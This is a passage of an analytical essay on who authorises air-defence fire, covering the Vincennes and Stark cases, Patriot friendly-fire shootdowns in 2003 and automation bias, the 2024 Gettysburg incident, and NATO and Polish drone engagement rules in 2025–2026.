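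The attack on *Stark* probably made Rogers less willing to wait, but it does not explain the false transponder reading, the reports of a dive that never happened or the fight with the gunboats. Faced with all three, a captain who had never heard of *Stark* might well have fired too.

### Approval from Bahrain

Before he fired at the airliner, Rogers consulted his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship moored in Bahrain. Fogarty describes the message to Less as a statement of intent followed by a request for concurrence, while Crist calls it a request for permission. Less agreed and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Fogarty calls the instruction prudent, but *Vincennes* was already sending warnings.

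The only information Less had was the report from *Vincennes* that an F-14 was approaching and had ignored a challenge. He had no usable live data link, and the American radar plane in the air could not cover the whole Gulf. Airline schedules and routes were in his operations office, but nobody had plotted them in the room where he was working. His staff did not have time to check the report.

Fogarty judged that Less had been right to concur, given Less's confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. But the claim that the aircraft was an F-14 came from an operator who had misread another device, and Aegis's own tracking data contained no military code. Less therefore trusted the report partly because of a system that had recorded something different. In the terms of the earlier model, the centre's error rate was the same as the ship's, so its approval added a step but no information.

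More time alone would not have corrected the mistake. Headquarters reported the destruction of an F-14 soon after the shot. By 14:45 it had learned that flight 655 was overdue in Dubai, but at 16:30, more than nine hours after the missiles hit, a report from *Vincennes* still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe's first public account described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The account changed after analysts in Virginia read the ship's tapes.

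Less could have got a second opinion from *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*. An operator there read the airliner's civilian code and judged it to be the regular flight that crews called the "Haj" flight. The operator remembered reporting this to the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere, only seconds before the launch according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. He had not necessarily recognised an airliner, because he relied partly on the aircraft's course past his ship and partly on the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The aircraft was also not flying towards him. But his crew had read its height and code correctly, and if Less had asked about either, he might have discovered the error.

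The chain of command made such a question less likely. At 06:51 headquarters placed *Sides* under Rogers's tactical control, so its crew now answered to him even though they had a more accurate picture than he did. A rule requiring confirmation from another ship's radar would have had a better chance of saving the airliner than one requiring an admiral's consent. But it would also have required a captain to hold fire against a real F-14 whenever no other ship was in range.

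On *Stark*, a requirement to ask permission to fire could only have caused further delay, since nobody on board had decided to shoot. Yet headquarters was better placed to help *Stark* than it was to help *Vincennes*, because it had the Mirage's position from another ship. At 8.58 it asked all its ships what they could detect of the aircraft. A few minutes later it asked *Stark* whether it was following the track. *Stark* replied that it was, and identified the aircraft as an Iraqi F-1. Both answers were correct, but headquarters did not learn from them that the captain was in his cabin and the weapons were on standby. About three minutes remained before the first launch, enough time for headquarters to order *Stark* to warn the pilot and get its weapons ready.

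## Patriot missile crews and automatic engagement in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had believed incorrect information from their computers, unlike the crew of *Vincennes*, who misreported information that their computer had recorded correctly.

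### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists mainly of a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the screens. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the crew and the computer share the decision to fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s.

When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it using rules about how it flies and whether it replies to an electronic query. The categories include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen, combines it with information from other sources, and applies the rules of engagement.

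In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Automatic mode resembles command by negation with a machine in the subordinate's place, but the operator may have only seconds to object and cannot ask for an explanation as a commander could ask a human subordinate.

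An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot covers the lower sky, which is full of friendly aircraft, so the Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the result and began to trust the mode too much.

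In 2003, an American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and each battery answered to a battalion headquarters. The rules of engagement allowed crews to fire at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Friendly aircraft were therefore in danger mainly when the computer displayed them as missiles.

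### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. They queried it electronically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the second Tornado's pilot and navigator.

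The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that several safeguards had failed separately. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and some such faults did not trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, possibly because the battery had poor contact with its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach the battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's separation from its headquarters rather than to a weapon operating without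 its crew.

American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but listed the rules among the contributing factors. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

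The board's more serious criticism was that the software used very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, covering many types available around the world. It thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's crew was following the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the base, which is supposed to mark an aircraft as friendly, but this approved flight path met the criteria as soon as the descent began.

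Asking first would probably have saved the Tornado, even if nobody had answered. The board judged that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. It also thought a crew with a wider view of the air traffic would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would have been risky, since an anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew. But neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's summary mentions any Iraqi anti-radiation missile being fired at a Patriot during the war. Under the earlier model, asking is generally the better choice when real attacks are that rare, even if the answer comes late.

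### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The next day, 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, damaging it but killing nobody. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and the pilot attacked in response. The Defense Science Board's public summary, in its only sentence on the incident, reports that the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system. It omits the timings, whether the F-16's transponder worked and whom the battery could reach by radio.

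The incident shows that pilots could face the same problem as Patriot crews. A pilot whose instruments warn of a missile radar also has to judge hostile intent, and in this case the pilot acted first. CBS News counted the case among three known failures by Patriot to tell friend from enemy during the war, but the pilot had also mistaken the battery for an enemy. Requiring him to ask a controller whether any friendly radar was nearby might have helped, if the controller had an up-to-date map of the batteries. It would also have left him exposed for longer if the radar had been Iraqi.

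### The American F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that American Patriot missiles were one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Two batteries then told the battalion command centre that an Iraqi missile was coming, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false radar track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring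 your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order let the first available launcher fire. A PAC-3 interceptor, the newer of the two types in use, uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, so the seeker found White's aircraft, and the interceptor killed him.

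The standby rule was a sensible attempt to put a human decision back into the process, but it allowed a single order both to prepare a shot and to fire it. The director apparently meant to use only commit authority, which covers the preparation, but the batteries' settings caused them to fire on that order. A separate fire command would have given everybody the chance to check again before firing, as commanders wanted.

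However, in the passage NBC News quotes from Central Command's investigation, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they did intend to fire. If so, requiring a separate command to fire might not have saved White, because the staff would have given it. Two batteries had reported the same missile, which looked like confirmation. But two radars affected by the same interference don't provide independent confirmation, and a command centre that receives only their reports can't easily tell a real missile from a shared error.

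Sources also disagree about what the computers got wrong. Central Command's summary treats the error as a misidentification of White's aircraft and does not explain it. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. In Hawley's account, the false track was unrelated to the F/A-18, which was in the wrong place. Better transponders would help if the system had misidentified White's aircraft, but not if Hawley is right, because the software would not have been querying the aircraft at all.

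An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the interceptors. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings, according to a newspaper article by Thomas Ricks reproduced by the AI Incident Database. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

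The Air Force responded by requiring Patriot units to get specific approval from an Air Force controller for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get such approval against a ballistic missile, so the new rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

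### Why the crews trusted the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without looking for other evidence or giving that evidence proper weight. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because no alarm has sounded. Hawley calls much the same tendency "over-trust" and lists it as a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns.

Hawley's explanation starts with the operators' job in automatic mode. They no longer control the battery from moment to moment but are supposed to watch it and step in when it goes wrong, which almost never happens. People are bad at staying alert for rare events, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. Operators also lose practice at doing the work themselves, so when something odd appears they are slow to notice it and work out what is happening. An Army general described the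 problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Wrongful shots were rare. About 60 batteries fired two in 30 days of operation, or roughly 1,800 battery-days. At that rate, a crew serving continuously would have met one such case in about two and a half years. Crews may well have seen false tracks more often, since this rough estimate counts only those that ended in a launch. Even so, few operators would have had any experience of their own to weigh against the Army's advice to trust the system.

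The wrongful shots were also rare relative to the opportunities for them. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But there were only nine real missiles to engage, so two errors meant that nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. An operator could reasonably consider the system extremely accurate, because it almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, and still trust any particular alarm too much.

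Hawley had described these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. A warrant officer on the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. This is impressive, but a paper listing the general weaknesses of automation would have fitted many possible accidents. It is more telling that after 1991 the Army put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

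The two shootdowns are weaker evidence of bias in the crews themselves. The crew that fired on the Tornado had no contrary reading to ignore, and their one independent check, the electronic query, seemed to confirm the classification. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board and Hawley disagree over whether anyone could have seen the error in time. Both cases show more clearly that the Army taught its crews to trust the machine and left them poorly equipped to question it. Laboratory experiments can separate bias from a lack of information, because the researcher controls what each person sees.

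The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training. Hawley is more pessimistic. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably, and that the official requirement for "positive human control" often means little more than having someone at the console. The two views are compatible if involvement means letting operators make real decisions about ambiguous tracks, which would do much more than adding another person to watch an automatic process. After 2003 the Army did change its training so that crews practised questioning the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that the training did not get much longer. In later tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script.

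### Decisions made before the crew sat down

The British findings make it possible to trace who had decided what before the Tornado appeared on the screen. The middle column is partly inferred, because the published summary gives more detail about the decisions than about who made them.

| Choice | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which flight paths count as those of an anti-radiation missile | The system's developers | Before the war |
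| Whether a battery may fire at such a missile without asking | Commanders who set the rules of engagement | Before the battery went into action |
| How far crews should trust the system, and how early they should fire | Army trainers and doctrine writers | Before the war |
| Which routes and heights returning aircraft should use | Airspace planners | Before the flight |
| Whether to operate without full communications | Commanders who deployed the battery | Before the flight |
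| Whether to launch | The crew | In about one minute |

The British summary describes the crew deciding and then launching, so they presumably had both the authority and the means to hold fire. But they would have had to reject the computer's classification, disregard their training and risk their lives on a suspicion for which they had no evidence. Standing rules normally leave the on-scene commander to judge hostile intent. In this case, whoever wrote the software's criteria had already decided that an object descending in a certain way and giving no electronic reply was probably attacking.

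Most of the earlier choices that endangered the Tornado were defensible individually. Broad criteria protect a crew against a missile that intelligence officers did not know the enemy had. Training people to fire early makes sense if hesitation would kill them. The danger came from the combination of these choices, and no one person was responsible for reviewing them all.

*Machine Failing* (2024), which includes *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases, traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy systems and develop software. This is a useful corrective to inquiries that examine only the operator. A headquarters that saw only the same symbol as the Patriot crew could have helped no more than the admiral in Bahrain did for *Vincennes*. An effective review would have had to come earlier, when somebody could have compared the missile criteria with Iraq's actual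 weapons and the descent paths into Ali Al Salem.

### The case for automatic fire

Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews left another six missiles alone because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The three airmen's deaths have to be weighed against the deaths those nine missiles might have caused. Nobody knows how many people they would have killed, but commanders also had to allow for chemical warheads.

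Despite his criticism, Hawley does not want to abolish automatic engagement. He says the steps in stopping a ballistic missile are too complex and too fast for people to carry out directly. He also describes the opposite of automation bias, in which operators trust the system too little, keep interfering and lose control during a large attack. If many missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on approving each shot may be overwhelmed.

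Nine missiles arrived over roughly a month in Iraq in 2003, too few to justify automatic fire by their numbers. The Defense Science Board wrote that the largely automatic protocol would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The need to react quickly was a reason for automatic fire, but a much stronger one against ballistic missiles than against anti-radiation missiles. Commanders could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required a further check before crews fired at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile. That would have given the Tornado a better chance while only slightly weakening the defence of the troops, although it would not have protected White, whom the crews shot down while trying to stop a ballistic missile.

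The board also called for reliable Mode 4 equipment, better data links between air defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures would have reduced error without slowing justified shots. Crews could not have made up for faulty Mode 4 equipment by acting faster or more cautiously, and the board was puzzled that the armed forces had never repaired it, since it had already performed poorly in many exercises.

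### Friendly fire since 2024

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which could mean a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Congressional Research Service figures, covered by Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, list the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire but do not establish how it happened. The American military has also investigated possible friendly fire in the loss of an F-16 near Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident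 downing F-16 fighter*. Because the cause has not been established in either case, neither is evidence about automatic engagement.

The Red Sea shootdown of December 2024 is a better comparison because the Navy has published its investigation, though with many passages blacked out. At about 2 a.m. local time on 22 December, the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed just behind the other. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

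The cruiser's identification system and its data link to other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew wrongly believed both were working. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the identification fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system.

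As with the Tornado, the crew took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft when the equipment was at fault. But the investigators were much harsher on the person who fired. They found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and they also blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The harsher judgment is probably fair, because the captain had more people and more sources of information than a Patriot crew with a radio relay. The short official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, weak support from the captain's team and a lack of cohesion as causes, but omits the faulty equipment.

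The strike group's headquarters could have stopped the firing. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The crew fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second aircraft. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

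In 2004 the British board's reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure on the Tornado and a check of every aircraft's replies after take-off. Twenty years later the people on watch aboard *Gettysburg* did not know that their identification system was not working.

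## NATO's rules for shooting down drones, 2025 and 2026

Each of NATO's 32 member governments decides how and where commanders may use the aircraft and missiles it lends the alliance, so two crews on the same duty may have different rules. In Iraq in 2003, a single operations centre controlled all the coalition's air defences. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, has had no such control in peacetime.

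NATO's peacetime air policing is also badly suited to drones. The alliance has run it since 1961, according to Centrum.cz's *Střela za víc než milion dolarů na dron za desítky tisíc*. Fighters wait on alert and take off to identify and intercept intruders. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, described air policing in NV's *NATO authorizes Baltic fighter jets to shoot down drones and aerial threats* as "intended for peacetime, when fighters respond to incidents by escorting them". An escort can prompt a bomber pilot to turn round, but it has no effect on a drone flying a programmed route.

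Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other allies have taken turns policing their airspace since 2004. A single shot there can involve a Romanian pilot, an Estonian village and a NATO headquarters in Germany. The Romanian government answers for what its pilot does, and the Estonian government for anyone the wreckage hits. Both governments have some reason to want a say before the pilot fires, but the drone may be over another country by the time both have been consulted.

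### The incursions

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian air attack on Ukraine, 19 drones flew into Poland. According to Brussels Signal's *Poland embarrassed for misleading UN on damage from drone incursion* (2025), allied aircraft shot down four of them, the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no attacks on targets in Poland and suggested that its drones could not fly that far (Michigan Public, 2025).

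One of the shots may have hit a house in Wyryki, in eastern Poland. Early reports blamed a drone for the damage, but sources of the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, quoted in Babel's *Media*, said an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16 hit the house after the missile's guidance failed. The missile weighs over 150 kg, but its fuses kept it from exploding. Prosecutors had not confirmed this account when the article appeared. If this account is right, the pilot had authority to fire and chose a proper target, yet the shot still damaged a house. In the earlier model, a justified shot causes no loss, which is a reasonable assumption at sea but a poor one over inhabited land.

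Firing at drones is also expensive. A Shahed-136-type attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an AIM-120 missile costs more than a million. Centrum.cz describes cheaper laser-guided rockets, but somebody has to mark the target with a laser, and they work best against slow drones. A force that let every pilot fire freely could use up its expensive missiles on decoys.

The incursions continued. *NATO pregătește schimbări în apărarea aeriană* (Ion, 2026) lists drones over Romania, violations of Estonian airspace and suspicious drones over Latvia, and mentions injuries and damage. Earlier in 2026, Iran also launched ballistic missiles towards Turkey, a NATO member, which a NATO official said had made a common approach more urgent.

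NATO's Baltic air policing mission had never fired a shot before 2026. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia, and on 8 June a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia, according to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Sytas reported for Reuters that both were suspected to be stray Ukrainian drones. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2026) attributes most of the recent incursions to Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming had pushed off course. After the Latvian incident, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said such incursions showed Russia's "dangerous and reckless actions", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO confronts drone threats in Latvia as defence spending soars*.

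So the alliance's pilots had probably fired on a friendly country's aircraft, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. But nobody was on board, and a stray drone may be carrying explosives no matter who launched it. Getting the owner wrong did little harm, but it would have been far more serious to mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

### What the allies proposed and what they adopted

Allies had been discussing their national conditions since at least October 2025, and Grynkewich put his proposals to the 32 ambassadors early in 2026. In June Politico described the plan, citing two diplomats and an alliance official, and European Pravda summarised its report. The plan would let Grynkewich move weapons around the alliance and set their readiness levels without formal approval. It would also officially add missile defence systems to the fighter patrols, which would become air defence missions.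 Some allies had long complained that the national conditions created a patchwork of rules and slowed him down. The official said countries always turn to NATO when a drone enters their airspace, but NATO also needs them to lift their restrictions.

Moving a battery nearer the border or raising its readiness shortens the response time but doesn't determine who may decide to fire. A government could accept both measures and still insist on approving each shot.

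At the Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July 2026, the allies agreed to turn the air policing mission in the Baltic states into an air defence mission. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that the supreme commander would get wider powers and that the allies would clarify the pilots' powers. Officers would no longer have to consult at the political level before shooting down a drone that had entered NATO airspace. He added that ordinary people would notice no difference.

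Accounts of the reform disagree about who may decide to fire. LB.ua, another Ukrainian site, reports that pilots may destroy threatening objects on their own, but also that NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany will make the decisions. The second version is probably more accurate, because LB.ua attributes it to Pevkur, whose country hosts some of the aircraft. The reform seems to have moved the decision from politicians to officers, but a pilot may still need permission by radio before firing.

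Even that may have changed less than it appears. Grosswald reports that NATO command had already made the decision in the two shoot-downs of May and June. The capitals gave up a consultation, but according to Grosswald they can still attach conditions to their own jets, which limit what their pilots do.

The new mission began on 1 August, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence. In September Lithuania's ministry confirmed the change, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). On 15 September Italian jets shot down a drone, probably Russian, over the Kaišiadorys district of Lithuania. It is unclear whether the new arrangement made that shot quicker, since two crews had already shot down drones under the old one.

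| Subject | Proposal before the summit | Ankara, July 2026 | Practice by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic mission | Air defence instead of air policing | Agreed | In force since 1 August |
| Decision to shoot down a drone | Fewer national conditions | No political consultation first | NATO officers decide, but members can still restrict their own jets |
| Moving weapons and setting readiness | Supreme commander acts without formal approval | Wider powers for him, exact extent unclear | Lithuania reports quicker and more flexible deployment |
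| Ground-based defences | Missile defence joins the fighter patrols | Part of the new mission | Baltic fighters belong to a wider system that includes ground-based missiles |

Much of the equipment will come later. Rutte announced a $40 billion counter-drone initiative at the summit, and *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that a separate programme for the eastern flank should reach its first counter-drone capability in 2027. Until then, officers with wider authority to shoot down drones will often have only fighters and costly missiles for the task.

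### Six minutes on 30 July

Poland has its own fighters, and the debate there has mostly been about communication between the operational commander and the pilot. At about 3.40 a.m. on 30 July 2026, Polish radar detected an object flying west. It disappeared from radar at 3.46, before anyone had identified it, and crashed in a field at Tarnawa-Kolonia, 80 to 90 km from Ukraine. It was a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile with a warhead, and it left a crater about ten metres wide.

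The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, told parliament the next day that the operational commander and an F-16 pilot had the authority to shoot. He said they would have used it if the missile had threatened a populated area, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish defence minister rejects criticism over Russian missile incursion* (2026).

The operational commander, General Ireneusz Nowak, gave a different explanation in Rzeczpospolita's *Gen. Nowak* (2026). The missile flew just above the trees and returned a very faint radar echo, and the F-16s' older radars track such targets poorly. A pilot cannot fire at a target that neither the fighter's radar nor the heat-seeking heads of its own missiles can detect. One of the two fighters on duty was refuelling in the air when the missile crossed. It reached the missile's path within two minutes, and Nowak said it would have been ready to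 act if the missile had flown for longer.

The minister described a decision to hold fire, but by Nowak's account the crew had barely arrived in time to make one. Nowak's account is probably more reliable because he was closer to events and gave more detail. The pilot was not waiting for permission in either account.

Identifying the target was a more serious obstacle. General Tomasz Drewniak, a former head of the air force, said in Interia's *Dlaczego wojsko nie zestrzeliło obiektu ze wschodu?* that in peacetime a pilot had to identify an object before anyone could authorize firing at it, even from the ground. He thought the whole process would have taken about half an hour if the fighters had been waiting at their bases.

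That night also showed why the rule existed. A Ukrainian MiG-29 was flying along the border, and neither the F-16 pilot nor his commanders could identify it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Gen. Ireneusz Nowak nie wyklucza, że 30 lipca mogło dojść do bratobójczego* (2026). The F-16 and some ground-based defences were tracking it. If the MiG's pilot had lost concentration for 30 seconds, he would have entered Poland, Nowak said, and the Poles might have had to decide whether to fire on him.

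Ukraine had been sending Poland data on Russian missiles and drones but not on its own aircraft, whose movements it hides because Russia tries to destroy them on the ground. After 30 July, Nowak's command wrote to the Ukrainian military, which began to report its aircraft near the border. These reports probably did more to prevent a mistaken engagement than another layer of approval would have.

### The order of 17 September

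On the morning of 17 September 2026, Russia attacked western Ukraine with jet-powered drones. Poland sent up fighters, put its ground-based defences on alert and warned residents of two border provinces to take shelter. The airports at Lublin and Rzeszów stopped flights. One drone came down about four kilometres short of the border, near the crossing at Yahodyn, without ever entering Polish airspace. The Polish military's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Jacek Goryszewski, said it had either hit its target or met Ukrainian defences.

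Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, confirmed the same day that the operational commander had ordered his forces to shoot the drone down if it crossed the border. He called this an order with "preauthorisation". The pilot could fire once he had detected the drone, and no longer had to check with the commander that it was in range and that he could shoot. Tomczyk's remarks appear in a Polish Press Agency report, 24Kurier's *Dron uderzył 4 km od wschodniej granicy* (2026).

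The order was probably not unusual. AzerNEWS's *Polish military authorized to shoot down objects violating airspace* quotes Tomczyk as saying that the commander issues such orders in advance whenever this kind of situation arises, and that they cover Patriot crews as well as pilots.

This was predelegation with a simple condition. Eisenhower's commanders would have had to work out whether a nuclear war had begun, whereas a Polish pilot needed to know only which side of a line a drone was on. Deciding early saves time. An object as fast as the July missile, which flew at 800 to 900 km/h, would cover four kilometres in less than 20 seconds. If the pilot had to call the commander after it crossed the border and the exchange took a minute, it would be about 14 km inside Poland when the call ended.

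The commander also gave up little by deciding in advance, because he would have learned little more by waiting until the drone reached the border. Tomczyk said that Ukrainian, American and NATO data let Polish officers see beyond the range of their own radars and prepare for an object well before it arrived. But nobody could know beforehand what would be under the drone when the pilot was ready to fire, so the pilot or the controllers on duty would still have to judge that.

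When a journalist asked whether Poland might shoot such drones down over Ukraine, Tomczyk replied that only the whole alliance could approve that and that Poland would not act without its approval. Polish crews therefore have to watch a drone approach over Ukraine and may fire only when the wreckage is likely to fall on Poland.

### Identification by radar

On 17 September a journalist also asked Tomczyk whether fast drones had made it impractical to identify a target by eye before firing. He said no, explaining that identification was essential in peacetime because a pilot might otherwise shoot down a civilian light aircraft. Eleven days later he announced that Poland would stop requiring visual identification.

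The replacement is "positive identification", according to Notes From Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026). Crews will rely on radar and other data on an object's speed, height and path, combined with the absence of a friendly identification signal. Tomczyk said they would need a "sufficiently high degree of certainty". The pilot or the operational commander could decide on that basis, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. The defence minister was to sign the change within days.

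Poland's advance order delegated the authority to engage, but a pilot who had to see the target first might still have been too late. Its new standard drops the requirement to see the target, which removes both that delay and a check that did not depend on radar.

Under American doctrine, much of this evidence would count as procedural identification, the quicker but less reliable kind. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado relied on similar evidence. Speed and height together should distinguish a cruise missile from an airliner, which flies much higher, and from a light aircraft, which is much slower. They would help less with a fighter flying low and fast along the border, as the Ukrainian MiG-29 might have been.

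Polish crews have better links to other sensors than that Patriot crew had. If Ukrainian and Polish sensors have tracked an object from deep inside Ukraine, its history is good evidence of what it is, perhaps better than a glimpse from a cockpit at night. The new standard looks reasonable in such cases, but it is much riskier when an object that sensors have not already tracked appears close to the border, which is also when a crew has the least time.

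### Permission without a shot

Shortly before midnight on 23 November 2026, the Polish military reported that a Russian drone had crossed the border. The jet-powered drone flew about 20 km into Poland and returned to Ukraine after nine minutes, according to RMF24's *Dziewięć minut, 20 kilometrów. Nowe informacje o dronie, który wtargnął do Polski*. Bad weather had kept fighter jets on the ground, so the authority to shoot went to ground-based defences. Defence24's *A Russian drone over Poland* reports that the military decided not to shoot after the drone turned east, because of the risk of damage on the ground.

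No fighter was in the air, so no pilot could have looked at the drone first. In July Drewniak had said that in peacetime Poland did not fire from the ground without a pilot's identification. The November authorisation suggests that the new standard was in use by then, but the command did not mention identification in its statement, reprinted in Fronda's *Rosyjski dron nad Polską! Poznaliśmy komunikat wojska* (2026).

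Unofficial sources told the Polish Press Agency that the drone carried cameras and was probably on a reconnaissance flight. If so, holding fire may have let it leave with useful pictures. Grechko had a U-2 shot down over Cuba to prevent much the same thing. Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, thought the flight was probably deliberate and said Poland treated such drones as attack drones, though he did not know whether this one was armed. But once the drone had turned for the border, it threatened Poland much less, and shooting it down would still have dropped equally dangerous wreckage. The crews were right to wait, and they could do so because the order allowed them to shoot but did not require it.

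The case for delegating the decision to shoot rests more on how little time a future attack would allow than on past failures to get an answer in time. Governments that want faster decisions can point to the speed of the new weapons. On the night of 19 November alone, three Kh-101 missiles entered Poland and came down in three different places, injuring nobody. It is hard to name an incursion in 2026 that succeeded because somebody was waiting for permission. On 30 July the difficulties were detection and identification, and the Baltic crews shot down two drones before the reform.

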